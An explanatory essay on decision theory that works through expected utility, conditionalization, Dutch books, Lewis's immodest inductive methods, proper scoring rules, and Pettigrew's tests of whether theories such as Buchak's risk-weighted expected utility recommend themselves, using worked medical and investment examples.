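# Ideal decision procedures and whether an agent can assess its own from within

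## What would it mean for an agent to judge its own way of deciding?

A decision theory is a rule that sorts an agent's options into permissible and impermissible ones, given what the agent believes and values. An agent is anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed many decision theories, and these conflict. For example, one theory may permit a person with fixed beliefs and goals to take a gamble that another requires them to refuse. So an agent that wants to know whether it decides well has to ask, among other things, whether it follows the right theory. To answer, it has to use the way of deciding it already has, which is the one in doubt.

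In decision theory, deciding well means choosing what makes sense given the information one has. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz opens his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with ten miners in one of two shafts, rising water, and a rescuer who has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If she blocks the right one, all ten live; if she blocks the wrong one, all ten die; if she blocks neither, one dies. Someone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft, but the rescuer doesn't know. If she thinks the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one would lead to five deaths on average, compared with one if she blocks neither. Results are therefore a poor guide to the quality of a decision. A rescuer who blocks a shaft on a coin toss and saves all ten is lucky, and she would be wrong to take the result as proof of her judgment.

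### Two medicines

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) uses a smaller example. A patient has one of two illnesses, and her doctor can't tell which. Medicine 1 almost cures Illness 1 and does nothing for Illness 2. Medicine 2 completely cures Illness 2 but makes Illness 1 worse. The two illnesses are the *states* of the world, meaning the ways things might be, exactly one of which is actual. The two medicines are the *options*. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the patient values being in a given state after choosing a given option. Her present condition has a utility of 3. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

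| | Illness 1 (credence 0.4) | Illness 2 (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of its utilities in the various states, each multiplied by the credence in that state:

- Medicine 1: (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4
- Medicine 2: (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6

In general, the expected utility of an option *o* is *P*(*s*₁)·*o*(*s*₁) + … + *P*(*s*ₙ)·*o*(*s*ₙ), where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the states and *P* gives the agent's credences. Expected utility theory permits an option exactly when no alternative has a higher total, so the patient should take Medicine 2. The word "expected" is a little misleading because it refers to a weighted average, and a patient who takes Medicine 2 will end up at 0 or 10, never at 6. The ranking is fairly delicate, since Medicine 2 ranks first only while her credence in Illness 1 is below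 7/16, or 0.4375.

The theory takes the agent's utilities as given and does not specify what she ought to want. Those utilities can reflect concern for other people as easily as concern for herself.

In this example, taking a medicine neither changes which illness she has nor gives her evidence about it. For cases where acts and states are not independent, expected utility theory splits into two versions. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by how good the outcomes are that they would bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news would be that one was going to perform them. Both favour Medicine 2, but as Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they disagree in cases like Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice and filled the prize boxes accordingly.

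### The ideal Bayesian agent

Much of the theory of rational choice describes an idealized agent unlike any real one. This ideal Bayesian agent has coherent credences, updates them by conditionalization, maximizes expected utility, and needs no time or resources to compute.

Coherent credences obey the laws of probability. No credence is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. A patient who is 0.4 confident of Illness 1 and sure that she has exactly one of the two must therefore be 0.6 confident of Illness 2.

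Conditionalization is a rule for updating credences on new evidence. When the agent becomes certain of some evidence and learns nothing else, its new credence in any claim should equal its old credence in the claim and the evidence together, divided by its old credence in the evidence. Suppose the patient takes a blood test that comes back positive for 90 per cent of people with Illness 1 and 30 per cent of people with Illness 2. Before the result, her credence that she has Illness 1 and will test positive is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and her credence that she has Illness 2 and will test positive is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so her credence in a positive result is 0.54. If the result is positive, her credence in Illness 1 should rise from 0.4 to 0.36/0.54, or two thirds. Medicine 1 then has an expected utility of 7 and Medicine 2 has about 3.3, so she should switch to Medicine 1.

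This agent differs most sharply from a real one in the assumption that computation takes no time or effort. The ideal agent does every such sum instantly, however many states there are, and overlooks no logical consequence of what it believes. Thirty yes-or-no questions are enough to divide the possibilities into more than a billion states, each of which needs a credence. How useful the ideal is to agents who can't manage that is a serious and separate question.

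The usual argument that credences should be coherent is based on betting. Suppose the patient had credence 0.6 in Illness 1 and also 0.6 in Illness 2. She would then seem to regard £6 as a fair price for a bet that pays £10 if she has Illness 1, and the same price as fair for a bet that pays £10 if she has Illness 2. If she buys both, she pays £12 and collects £10, whichever illness she has. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that, according to a theorem, a clever bettor can do this to anyone whose credences break the probability laws and who bets accordingly. The argument's conclusion is that one ought to obey those laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* classes the argument as a "pragmatic self-defeat test". The description fits because the patient can see from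 her own prices, without anyone else's opinion about her illness, that she is guaranteed to lose money.

The theorem is solid, but the step from it to a requirement on belief is less secure. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Schwarz says he knows of no satisfactory statement of the argument, and then attempts one. One worry is that the bets have to pay out in something whose value to the agent is proportional to its quantity, and such a commodity may not always exist. Pettigrew (2025) lists this among the standard replies in *Choosing from a point of view*, an Oxford lecture. The parallel argument for conditionalization is weaker still, because its losing bets come at different times. Some philosophers think of a person at two times as something like two people, and two people can lose money between them without either being irrational.

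Coherence also demands rather little. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 pass, and so do 0.99 and 0.01.

### A standard for choices and a way of making them

Expected utility theory is a standard for judging choices, and nothing so far requires the patient to multiply probabilities by utilities. A *decision procedure* is the series of steps an agent follows to reach a choice, and it can differ from the standard. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023) describes how people who are reluctant to weigh costs and benefits case by case, and who know they may err, adopt rules and presumptions instead.

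The procedure "find the likelier illness and treat that one" is quick, and it selects Medicine 2 for the patient, as expected utility theory does. With the utilities in the table, the two agree whenever her credence in Illness 1 is below 0.4375 or above 0.5. Between those values, the procedure selects Medicine 2 even though Medicine 1 has the higher expected utility, but the shortfall is always less than one unit, which a busy clinic could accept.

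The same shortcut can also be fatal. In Schwarz's example, a forager finds a mushroom and has credence 0.8 that it is edible and 0.2 that it is a death cap. A good meal has a utility of 1, going hungry −1 and death −100. A forager who acts on the likelier state eats the mushroom. Eating it has an expected utility of −19.2, compared with −1 for leaving it alone.

An agent that already accepts expected utility theory can therefore evaluate its own shortcuts, at least in principle, by comparing the options they select with those the theory permits. The comparison may be laborious, but it isn't paradoxical. It also explains why a procedure can depart from the correct theory without counting as evidence against it. Pettigrew grants that using a correct theory might be a bad idea for someone who could never work out what it permits, but he sets that case aside by assuming that an agent who uses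 a theory does end up with an option the theory permits. The harder problem that remains is how to evaluate the theory itself.

### The circle

A second patient has the same table and the same credences but follows *maximin*, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 3 for Medicine 1 and 0 for Medicine 2, so she takes Medicine 1. The two patients disagree only about how to choose.

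They could appeal to intuition. One might say that a sensible person guards against disaster, and the other might point to an attractive general principle that maximin violates. Pettigrew thinks such arguments tend to end in stalemate, since people feel these intuitions to different degrees and some feel both. He looks for a neutral standard in the purpose of decision theories. They are accounts of means and ends, so it seems natural to judge them by how well they serve as means to people's ends.

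How well each rule serves the patient depends on the illness. The expected-utility patient gets 10 if it is Illness 2 and 0 if it is Illness 1, while the maximin patient gets 3 and 9. To reach an overall verdict, someone has to weigh these results against each other. If the patients weigh them by credence, expected utility theory wins by 6 to 5.4. If they compare worst cases, maximin wins by 3 to 0. Each method of comparison uses one of the two rules being compared. Assessing anything as a means to one's ends requires a theory of which means are rational, and here that theory is what the patients are trying to assess.

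One promising way out is to find a case where a rule does badly by any standard. Pettigrew gives one for maximin. An agent first chooses between 1 unit for sure and a gamble that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. It then chooses between 1 unit for sure and a gamble that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Maximin requires the sure thing both times, for a total of 2, but taking both gambles would have paid 3 whatever the weather. A follower of maximin can't dismiss this as a failure only by someone else's standard, because maximin also forbids choosing an option when another is better in every state.

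Pettigrew nevertheless thinks this proves less than it seems to. It concerns one particular pair of choices, and a tool that fails in one situation may make up for it in others. Whether maximin does so depends on how much weight the other situations get, and setting those weights requires a decision theory, so the assessment is circular again. He proposes accepting the circularity and using each theory to judge itself. Passing would be only weak support for a theory, since one that permits every option also permits its own use. Failing would be more significant, because the theory's followers already accept the standard it fails to meet.

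### What an agent can ask about itself

"Do I decide well?" covers at least three different questions, and the methods for answering them have little in common.

An agent may ask whether it would choose its own decision rule. Its options are then *picking strategies*, plans that each name one option for every decision problem the agent might face. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) points out that a decision theory applies to the choice among these plans as well as to single decisions, once the agent has some view of which problems are likely to come up. In his Oxford lecture, Pettigrew asks whether you would be happy for anyone else who uses your theory to choose on your behalf. The question is trivial if the agent knows exactly which problem is coming. The expected-utility patient wants a delegate who will pick Medicine 2, and the maximin patient wants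 one who will pick Medicine 1. The question is a real test when the agent doesn't know what it will face, because a rule that looks right for each single decision may compare badly with some rival across the whole range. A theory that passes is *self-recommending*, and one that rules out choosing in the way it prescribes is *self-undermining*.

An agent may also ask **whether it expects its beliefs to be accurate**, even when no choice of medicine is involved. Suppose the patient has credence 0.4 in Illness 1 and a second doctor has credence 0.7. The true value is 1 if she has the illness and 0 if she doesn't. She can ask whether she expects her credence to be closer to that value than his. She has to use her own credences to answer, and the answer depends partly on how she measures closeness. The philosopher David Lewis called a method of forming beliefs *immodest* if, by the estimates it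 produces, it is at least as accurate as any rival. An agent could do well by this standard and still choose terribly, because it could follow a foolish rule for acting on excellent beliefs.

The agent may also want to know **whether it can verify its reasoning**. Before it relies on its own inferences, or hands its work to a successor that will reason on its behalf, it would like to establish that everything it or the successor proves is true. The other questions called for an estimate, but this one requires a proof, because a single false theorem would refute the claim. The agent has to construct that proof with its own axioms and rules of inference. However, in classical logic, a reasoner whose axioms contradict one another can prove anything, including that its axioms are consistent.

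A last patient has taken her credences from a horoscope and is 0.99 confident that she has Illness 1. She is coherent and correctly maximizes expected utility. If she had to pick a delegate to choose between the two medicines, she would want one who chooses as she does, and she would expect the second doctor's 0.7 to be further from the truth than her own 0.99. She takes Medicine 1. If she has Illness 2, she stays at 3 when she could have had 10. To catch the mistake, she needs an *outside standard*, a test whose result doesn't depend on her own judgment. A tissue sample might supply one, although she would still have to decide whether to have it taken and how much to trust the result.

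## Should a method of forming beliefs rate itself the most accurate?

The two patients who disagreed about how to choose couldn't settle the matter without using one of the disputed rules. Similarly, people who want to know which method of forming beliefs is the most accurate need some method to answer that question. Lewis (1971) asked in *Immodest Inductive Methods* what happens if they use the one they already have.

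An *inductive method*, as Lewis uses the term, is a function that takes a hypothesis and some evidence and returns a number between 0 and 1. To trust a method is to adopt those numbers as one's credences. A method also yields estimates of quantities. To estimate a racehorse's speed, one multiplies each speed it might have by the number the method assigns to that speed, then adds up the results. A method's accuracy is also a quantity that depends on what the world is like, so a person can use any method to estimate its own accuracy or that of any other method.

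In Lewis's terms, one method *recommends* another if, by the first's estimates, the second is at least as accurate as every rival. A method is *immodest* if it recommends itself. Whether a method is immodest depends on which rivals it is compared with, how one measures accuracy, and what evidence one has.

Lewis compares the situation to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader would already have to trust one of the magazines to learn which deserves trust. Suppose *Consumer Bulletin* ranks *Consumer Reports* first and itself as unacceptable. A reader who trusted *Consumer Bulletin* completely would then have to stop trusting it. If it instead ranks itself first, the reader learns very little, since a bad magazine could do the same. Lewis borrows an example of this from the philosopher S. F. Barker, in which a crystal-gazer looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing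 is reliable and gets the answer yes.

Immodesty is therefore necessary for trust but not sufficient. It is necessary for anyone who wants to maximize accuracy. If they trust a method that estimates a rival to be more accurate, they have to switch to the rival, and if the rival isn't immodest either, they have to switch again. Their trust can be stable only if the method is immodest. This doesn't support the crystal-gazer's method, because many other methods may also be immodest, and hers still has to compete with them on other grounds.

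How much the test helps in choosing a method depends on how many otherwise acceptable methods pass it. It settles the choice if exactly one passes and doesn't help if they all do.

### Carnap's lambda-methods

To find out how many pass, Lewis examined a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described in 1952. They apply to things that fall into a fixed number of kinds, such as red and black balls in an urn, and can be used to work out how confident one should be that the next ball is red after drawing some of the others.

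It seems sensible to go by the proportion of red balls drawn so far when the sample is large, and to stay near one half when it is small. Carnap's methods do both by adding λ (lambda) imaginary balls to the real ones, divided equally among the kinds. The credence that the next ball is red is the proportion of red balls in this *augmented sample*. If there are *k* kinds, and *s*ᵢ of the *s* things observed belong to kind *i*, the credence that the next thing belongs to kind *i* is (*s*ᵢ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

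Suppose someone has drawn one ball and it is red. With λ = 2, the augmented sample has one real red ball, one imaginary red ball and one imaginary black ball, so the credence that the next is red is 2/3. With λ = 0, there are no imaginary balls, so the whole sample is red and the credence is 1.

| λ | Credence in red after 1 ball, red | Credence in red after 100 balls, 90 red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
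| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

λ measures how cautiously a method learns from experience. Methods with low values soon give similar estimates, but a person who has seen only a few balls needs to know which value to use.

### One survivor, and sometimes the wrong one

Lewis adopted a measure of accuracy that Carnap had used. Take every sample of some small fixed size that one could draw from the universe. For each sample, use the method to estimate how common each kind is in the whole universe, and square the error. The average of these squares is the method's inaccuracy. (Lewis, like Carnap, worked with an approximation to this average.)

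From this, Lewis derived a formula for the value that a given λ-method recommends:

λ′ = (1 − *E*) / (*E* − 1/*k*)

Here *E* is the method's estimate of the sum of the squared relative frequencies of the kinds. The sum is 1 if everything belongs to one kind and 1/*k* if all *k* kinds are equally common. A higher *E* means that the method estimates the universe to be more uniform, and it then recommends less caution.

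Suppose the urn is very large and someone has drawn ten balls, all red. With λ = 2, *E* is about 0.859, so the recommended value is 0.141/0.359, or about 0.39. Applying the formula again with λ = 0.39 gives about 0.07, and further rounds push the value towards 0. The process stops at λ = 0, where the method is certain that every ball is red, so *E* is 1 and the recommended value is 0/(1 − 1/2) = 0.

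Lewis proved that, for any complete description of a sample, exactly one λ-method is immodest. That method has λ = 0 if the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, and a positive λ otherwise. For a sample of seven red balls and three black ones from a very large urn, the formula gives λ = 14.

Lewis rejected this answer, even though one might have hoped for a unique one, because λ = 0 is a terrible method. After a single red ball is drawn, it requires certainty that the next one will be red. Before any ball is drawn, it requires certainty that any two balls are the same colour. If only immodest λ-methods are acceptable, then someone with an empty or uniform sample has no acceptable method. Lewis considered this worse than ordinary scepticism because the argument gives a good reason to reject every inductive method, while an ordinary sceptic claims only that there is no good reason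 to adopt any particular one.

He still thought that immodesty was a fair requirement, since the argument from stable trust didn't depend on how one measures accuracy. He suggested either looking outside Carnap's family of methods or changing the measure, and preferred the second. Carnap had used the measure without arguing for it.

The mixed samples also suggest that something is wrong with the measure. After seven red balls and three black, the immodest value of λ is 14. If the next ball is red, it drops to about 7. A person who always switched to the immodest method would become half as cautious after one unsurprising draw. They would also violate conditionalization, since someone who conditionalizes keeps the same λ as evidence comes in.

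### Spielman's remedy

Carnap's measure counts errors that the person cannot make. Someone who has drawn ten red balls will base their estimate on those ten balls, but the measure also counts how well each method would have done with other small samples, including samples that conflict with what they have seen. In an urn that is probably almost all red, an incautious method would do well with most small samples, which is why someone using λ = 2 would expect a lower value to do better on this measure. This has little bearing on which method to use with the ten balls they drew.

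Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, describes the remedy, which is to disregard accuracy in circumstances that the evidence rules out when estimating a method's accuracy. Spielman proved that, with this change, every λ-method is immodest on any evidence. In his original paper, Lewis had considered a similar change, averaging only over samples that include the one actually drawn, but had dismissed it because λ = 0 was still the only immodest method when the sample was empty.

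Spielman concluded that Lewis's criterion was "of no value", which seems right if the aim is to choose between λ-methods. A person with λ = 2 and a person with λ = 1,000 both meet it, though after ninety red balls in a hundred the first is 0.89 confident of red and the second 0.54. The argument from stable trust still holds, because a requirement can be genuine even if every candidate meets it. But changing only the definition of accuracy increased the number of methods that met the criterion from one to all of them.

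### How the measure of accuracy decides

A single credence is enough to show the same effect. Suppose a weather forecaster has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. The truth is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She wants to know which credence, *x*, she should expect to be closest to the truth.

If she measures inaccuracy by squared error, the expected inaccuracy of *x* is 0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*x* − 0.7)². This is lowest when *x* is 0.7. If she measures it by absolute error, the distance from the truth, the expected inaccuracy is 0.7(1 − *x*) + 0.3*x*, or 0.7 − 0.4*x*. This keeps falling until *x* reaches 1.

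| Credence in rain | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain has an immodest credence, meaning that she should expect it to be more accurate than any other. If absolute error is used instead, she should expect to do better by being certain of rain, even though she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will stay dry.

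A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a set of credences, given what turns out to be true. It is *strictly proper* if anyone with coherent credences expects their own set to receive a lower penalty than any other. Squared error is strictly proper and absolute error is not. Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, shows that if the penalty is the error raised to some fixed power, the rule is strictly proper only when that power is 2. With cubed error, a forecaster whose credence is 0.7 would expect a credence of about 0.60 to do best. Other kinds of rules are also strictly proper, such as the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Strictly proper rules can penalize the same mistake differently. The logarithmic penalty for being certain of a falsehood is infinite, while the squared error is just 1.

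The philosopher John Norton describes how squared error entered forecasting in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*. Around 1950, meteorologists were adjusting their forecasts to improve their ratings, and the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a rating system they couldn't exploit. If an employer docked a forecaster's pay by absolute error, a forecaster who thought rain was likely would do best to announce that it was certain. With squared error, she does best by announcing what she believes. Philosophers have since used such rules to evaluate credences, whether or not anyone announces them.

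### Does this beg the question?

If we choose squared error as a measure because it makes coherent credences immodest, we learn little from finding that they are immodest by squared error. Is there a reason to use a proper rule that doesn't depend on assuming that coherent credences should be immodest?

Joyce adapts an argument from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A person whose credences are modest expects some other credences to be more accurate, so her own beliefs give her a reason not to rely on them. Joyce compares her to someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it". A scoring rule is bad if it makes credences modest when they are clearly right. Any coherent credences could be clearly right, because someone could know that the objective chances had exactly those values and know nothing else relevant. A good rule must therefore never make coherent credences modest, so it must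 be strictly proper.

Joyce grants that this will convince only people who accept both premises. He thinks the premise that any coherent credences could be right is hard to deny. The objection to modesty is more controversial, and the critic Patrick Maher has defended absolute error as a natural measure. Teachers use something like it when they average a student's marks.

A fair die shows a more serious problem with absolute error. The obvious credence for each face is 1/6. Whichever face comes up, the total absolute error is 5/6 for that face plus 1/6 for each of the other five, or 10/6. Someone with credence 0 in every face has a total error of only 1. So, as Joyce points out, however the die lands, this measure rates certainty that no face will come up as more accurate than the obvious credences. The comparison doesn't use any estimate of one's own accuracy, so the objection works even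 for people who see nothing wrong with modesty.

Proper rules also appear in an argument that everyone's credences should be coherent, where the charge of circularity is more serious. The patient whose credences were 0.6 in each of two illnesses, exactly one of which she had, has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever illness it is. Credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.50 either way. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a lower squared error in every possible case. This seems to prove, without appealing to bets, that coherence helps accuracy.

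Norton objects that the proof depends on the exact choice of rule and fails if the power is changed from 2 to 2.01. In the die example, a power of 2.01 makes credences of about 0.169 in each face more accurate than 1/6 however the die lands, even though they add up to more than 1. Norton also notes that under squared error the patient would expect a better score, judging by her own credences, if she replaced her 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.5 and 0.5. The rule was supposed to elicit people's real credences, but it does so only for people who are already coherent. He concludes that the assumption of probabilities is hidden in the choice of rule, and that it must be hidden somewhere in any such proof, since the premises of a deductive argument have to be at least as strong as its conclusion.

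That last point applies to every valid argument, so it can't be the flaw in this one. A better test is whether someone could accept the premises before accepting the conclusion. Joyce proves a version that doesn't assume a proper rule. It requires that penalties be finite and vary smoothly, that moving credences closer to the truth always lower the penalty, and that no other credences do at least as well as a coherent set in every possible case. Under these conditions, every incoherent set does worse in every case than some coherent one. The last condition is fairly easy to accept for the die, because it is hard to believe that 1/6 is the wrong credence for each face. But the condition applies to all coherent credences and to no incoherent ones, and someone who thinks that 0.6 and 0.6 might be reasonable would want to know why. Joyce's argument should therefore reassure people who already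 find coherent credences sensible, but it gives a determined opponent much less reason to change.

A proper rule creates a different problem for a coherent person who wonders whether her beliefs are any good, because it guarantees that she will expect no other credences to be more accurate than her own. The patient with credence 0.4 in Illness 1 expects a squared error of 0.24 from her own credence and 0.33 from the second doctor's 0.7. The doctor expects 0.21 from his own and 0.30 from hers, so each expects to be the more accurate. The patient who took her credence of 0.99 from a horoscope expects a squared error of only 0.01, because a coherent person's expected squared error shrinks as her credence approaches 0 or 1. If she has Illness 2, her actual squared error is 0.98.

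## Which theories of choice would choose themselves?

If accuracy is measured by squared error, a coherent person always expects her own credences to be the most accurate. But someone who faithfully follows a decision theory may conclude, when she uses it to plan ahead, that her future choices should follow some other rule. Pettigrew and colleagues test decision theories for this problem, and find that expected utility theory passes while several of its best-known rivals fail.

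### The test

An investor is about to travel and doesn't know what the market will offer, so she has to leave her stockbroker a picking strategy, with an instruction for each choice that might come up. To rank the possible strategies, she needs credences about which choice the broker will face and how each investment will turn out. In each case, a strategy is exactly as good as the option it leads the broker to pick, so she can compare strategies with her usual theory of choice.

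A strategy *fits* a theory if it never picks an option the theory forbids. In his Oxford lecture, Pettigrew calls a theory *strongly* self-undermining if it forbids every strategy that fits it, and *weakly* self-undermining if it forbids some of them. An investor whose theory is strongly self-undermining wouldn't want any broker who shares it to choose for her. If her theory is only weakly self-undermining, she would want some of those brokers to choose for her but not others.

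### Why expected utility theory passes

The patient from the earlier example is 0.4 confident that she has Illness 1. By her credences, Medicine 1 has an expected utility of 5.4 and Medicine 2 has 6. A Medicine 3 could also exist, worth 5 whichever illness she has. In that case, suppose she thinks the pharmacy is equally likely to offer her Medicines 1 and 2 or Medicines 1 and 3. If she follows expected utility theory, she will choose Medicine 2 from the first pair and Medicine 1 from the second. The expected utility of that strategy is (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 5.4) = 5.7. Any other strategy replaces the 6 with 5.4, or the 5.4 with 5, or both, so it has a lower expected utility.

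The general proof has the same form. Let *μ*(*D*) be the agent's credence that she will face decision problem *D*, and *P*(*s*) her credence in state *s*. The expected utility of a strategy is the sum, over all the problems she might face, of

*μ*(*D*) × [the sum over all states of *P*(*s*) × the utility in *s* of what the strategy picks from *D*].

The part in brackets is the expected utility of the option picked from *D*. A strategy that fits expected utility theory always picks an option that maximizes this number. The total is a weighted average of these numbers, so it is as high as possible when each of them is, and no other strategy can do better. A strategy that picks a worse option in some problem has a lower average, unless the agent is certain that she won't face that problem.

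This proof assumes that the agent learns nothing about the state from finding out which problem she faces. Pettigrew and colleagues show that the result holds without this assumption if she conditionalizes on the problem before choosing. The states must still be independent of her acts, as they are in the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory. The proof uses the same *P*(*s*) whatever she picks, which would be wrong if someone had predicted her choice and arranged the states accordingly.

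The expected loss from delegating a decision is closely connected to squared error. Suppose a forecaster who is 0.7 confident of rain will be able to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A delegate with credence *q* would buy whenever the price was below *q*. The forecaster expects to gain 0.7*q* − *q*²/2 from using this delegate, which is highest when *q* is 0.7. For any other *q*, she expects to lose (*q* − 0.7)²/2 by delegating, which is half the squared difference between their credences. Pettigrew credits the statistician Mark Schervish and the philosopher Ben Levinstein with this way of deriving strictly proper scoring rules from decisions.

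### The Allais case

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way that violates expected utility theory. Each option's payout depends on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because 1A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer 2B to 2A, since they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. Expected utility theory can't allow both preferences. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under 1A as under 1B, and the same under 2A as under 2B, so they add the same expected utility to both options in each choice. On tickets 1 to 11, the two choices are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of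 Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, and several alternative theories allow the Allais preferences.

Suppose the investor follows one of these. She is 11 per cent confident that she will get to choose between two investments, Safe and Risky. Otherwise, she will receive £1m. The investments depend on a company that has a 1/11 chance of going bust. Safe pays £1m either way, while Risky pays £5m if the company survives and nothing if it doesn't. If she faced the choice, she would choose Risky.

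To write her instructions, she has to combine the two uncertainties. The chance that the choice comes up and the company goes bust is 11/100 × 1/11, or 1 per cent. The chance that the choice comes up and the company survives is 11/100 × 10/11, or 10 per cent.

| | Choice, company goes bust (1%) | Choice, company survives (10%) | No choice (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the broker to pick Safe | £1m | £1m | £1m |
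| Instruct the broker to pick Risky | £0 | £5m | £1m |

These are 1A and 1B again, and she prefers 1A. So she tells the broker to pick Safe, even though she would overrule him if she were on the phone when the choice came up. Her theory requires her to pick Risky at that point, but forbids her from telling the broker in advance to pick it.

If her theory favours Safe on the spot, a conflict arises when she will receive nothing if the choice doesn't come up. Her possible instructions then match 2A and 2B, so she tells the broker to pick Risky. If she is indifferent between Safe and Risky on the spot, the conflict is weaker, because her theory permits both options then and forbids only one of them in advance. But adding £1 to both of Risky's payoffs would break the tie and would hardly make her give up a certain £1m in the larger gamble, so the strong conflict returns.

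The argument assumes that the theory is *structural*, meaning that its verdicts depend only on the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. A choice about a lottery ticket and a choice about bankruptcy must get the same verdict if their probabilities and utilities match.

The trouble is not specific to Allais's figures. According to the *Independence axiom*, someone who prefers *a* to *b* should also prefer a gamble that gives her *a* with some probability, and *c* otherwise, to one that gives her *b* with the same probability, and *c* otherwise. Suppose a theory lets her prefer *a* to *b* but reverse her preference between the gambles. Let the probability in the gambles be her credence that she will get to choose between *a* and *b*, and let *c* be what she gets if she doesn't. The gambles are then her two possible sets of instructions. She prefers the instructions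 to pick *b*, although she would pick *a* herself. Any such reversal yields a case of self-undermining in this way.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed one of the main theories that permit the Allais preferences. One can calculate an option's expected utility by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Medicine 1 is worth at least 3, with a 0.4 chance of 6 more, so its expected utility is 3 + (0.4 × 6) = 5.4, as before. Buchak's theory lets the agent adjust these probabilities to reflect her attitude to risk. If the possible utilities from lowest to highest are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the option's *risk-weighted expected utility* is

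*u*₁ + *r*(probability of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(probability of *u*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁).

The *risk function* *r* turns a probability into a weight. It must be continuous and strictly increasing, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², the chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less, and the agent is averse to risk. Medicine 1 is then worth 3 + (0.16 × 6) = 3.96 and Medicine 2 is worth 0.36 × 10 = 3.6, so a patient with this risk function takes Medicine 1. Powers below 1 make an agent seek risk.

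Suppose the investor uses *r*(*x*) = *x*² and considers £5m twice as good as £1m, so her utilities for £0, £1m and £5m are 0, 1 and 2. If she chooses on the spot, Safe is worth 1 and Risky is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers Risky. When she writes her instructions, Safe is still worth 1, but Risky now gives her a 0.99 chance of at least £1m and a 0.10 chance of £5m. It is therefore worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, and she narrowly prefers Safe.

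She switches because the weight of an outcome depends on where it ranks among everything she might get, not because her opinion of the company has changed. On the spot, £5m has a weight of about 0.83 and £0 has about 0.17, so the prize counts for nearly five times as much as the loss. Once the likely £1m is included, £5m has a weight of 0.01 and £0 has about 0.02, so the prize counts for only half as much as the loss. In expected utility theory, the prize counts for ten times as much as the loss in both calculations.

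### How unusual does the uncertainty have to be?

A defender of Buchak's theory could say that the figures in the Allais case were chosen to create a problem for it. Few people are exactly 11 per cent confident that they will face one particular choice and certain that they will get a million pounds if they don't. If the theory supports its own use given the choices someone actually expects to face, the defender could ask why that person should care that it wouldn't if she expected different ones.

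The conflict can arise without a consolation prize. *Self-recommending decision theories*, the 2022 blog post in which Pettigrew first described the test, describes an agent with *r*(*x*) = *x*² who expects to face one of two problems. She thinks the two problems are equally likely, and that the two states are equally likely.

| Problem | Option | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted expected utility |
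|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3 | 6 | **3.75** |
| First | B | 2 | 8 | 3.50 |
| Second | C | 4 | 19 | **7.75** |
| Second | D | 7 | 9 | 7.50 |

She would pick A in the first problem and C in the second. But in advance, she values the strategy of picking A and C at 4.875 and the strategy of picking B and D at 5.125. She would therefore like a proxy to follow a rule that picks B and D, even though both choices are wrong by her own standards.

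In the 2025 paper, Pettigrew and his colleagues also consider an agent who expects to face a much wider range of problems than these two. Each problem is a choice between two options in two states. They draw the four utilities independently from a beta distribution, which covers a bounded range and can be flat or bunched towards either end or the middle. They vary both of its parameters from 1 to 5, the credence in the first state from 0.1 to 0.9, and the power in the risk function from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, leaving out 1. In all 3,375 combinations, the agent would prefer to use a slightly different risk function from her own.

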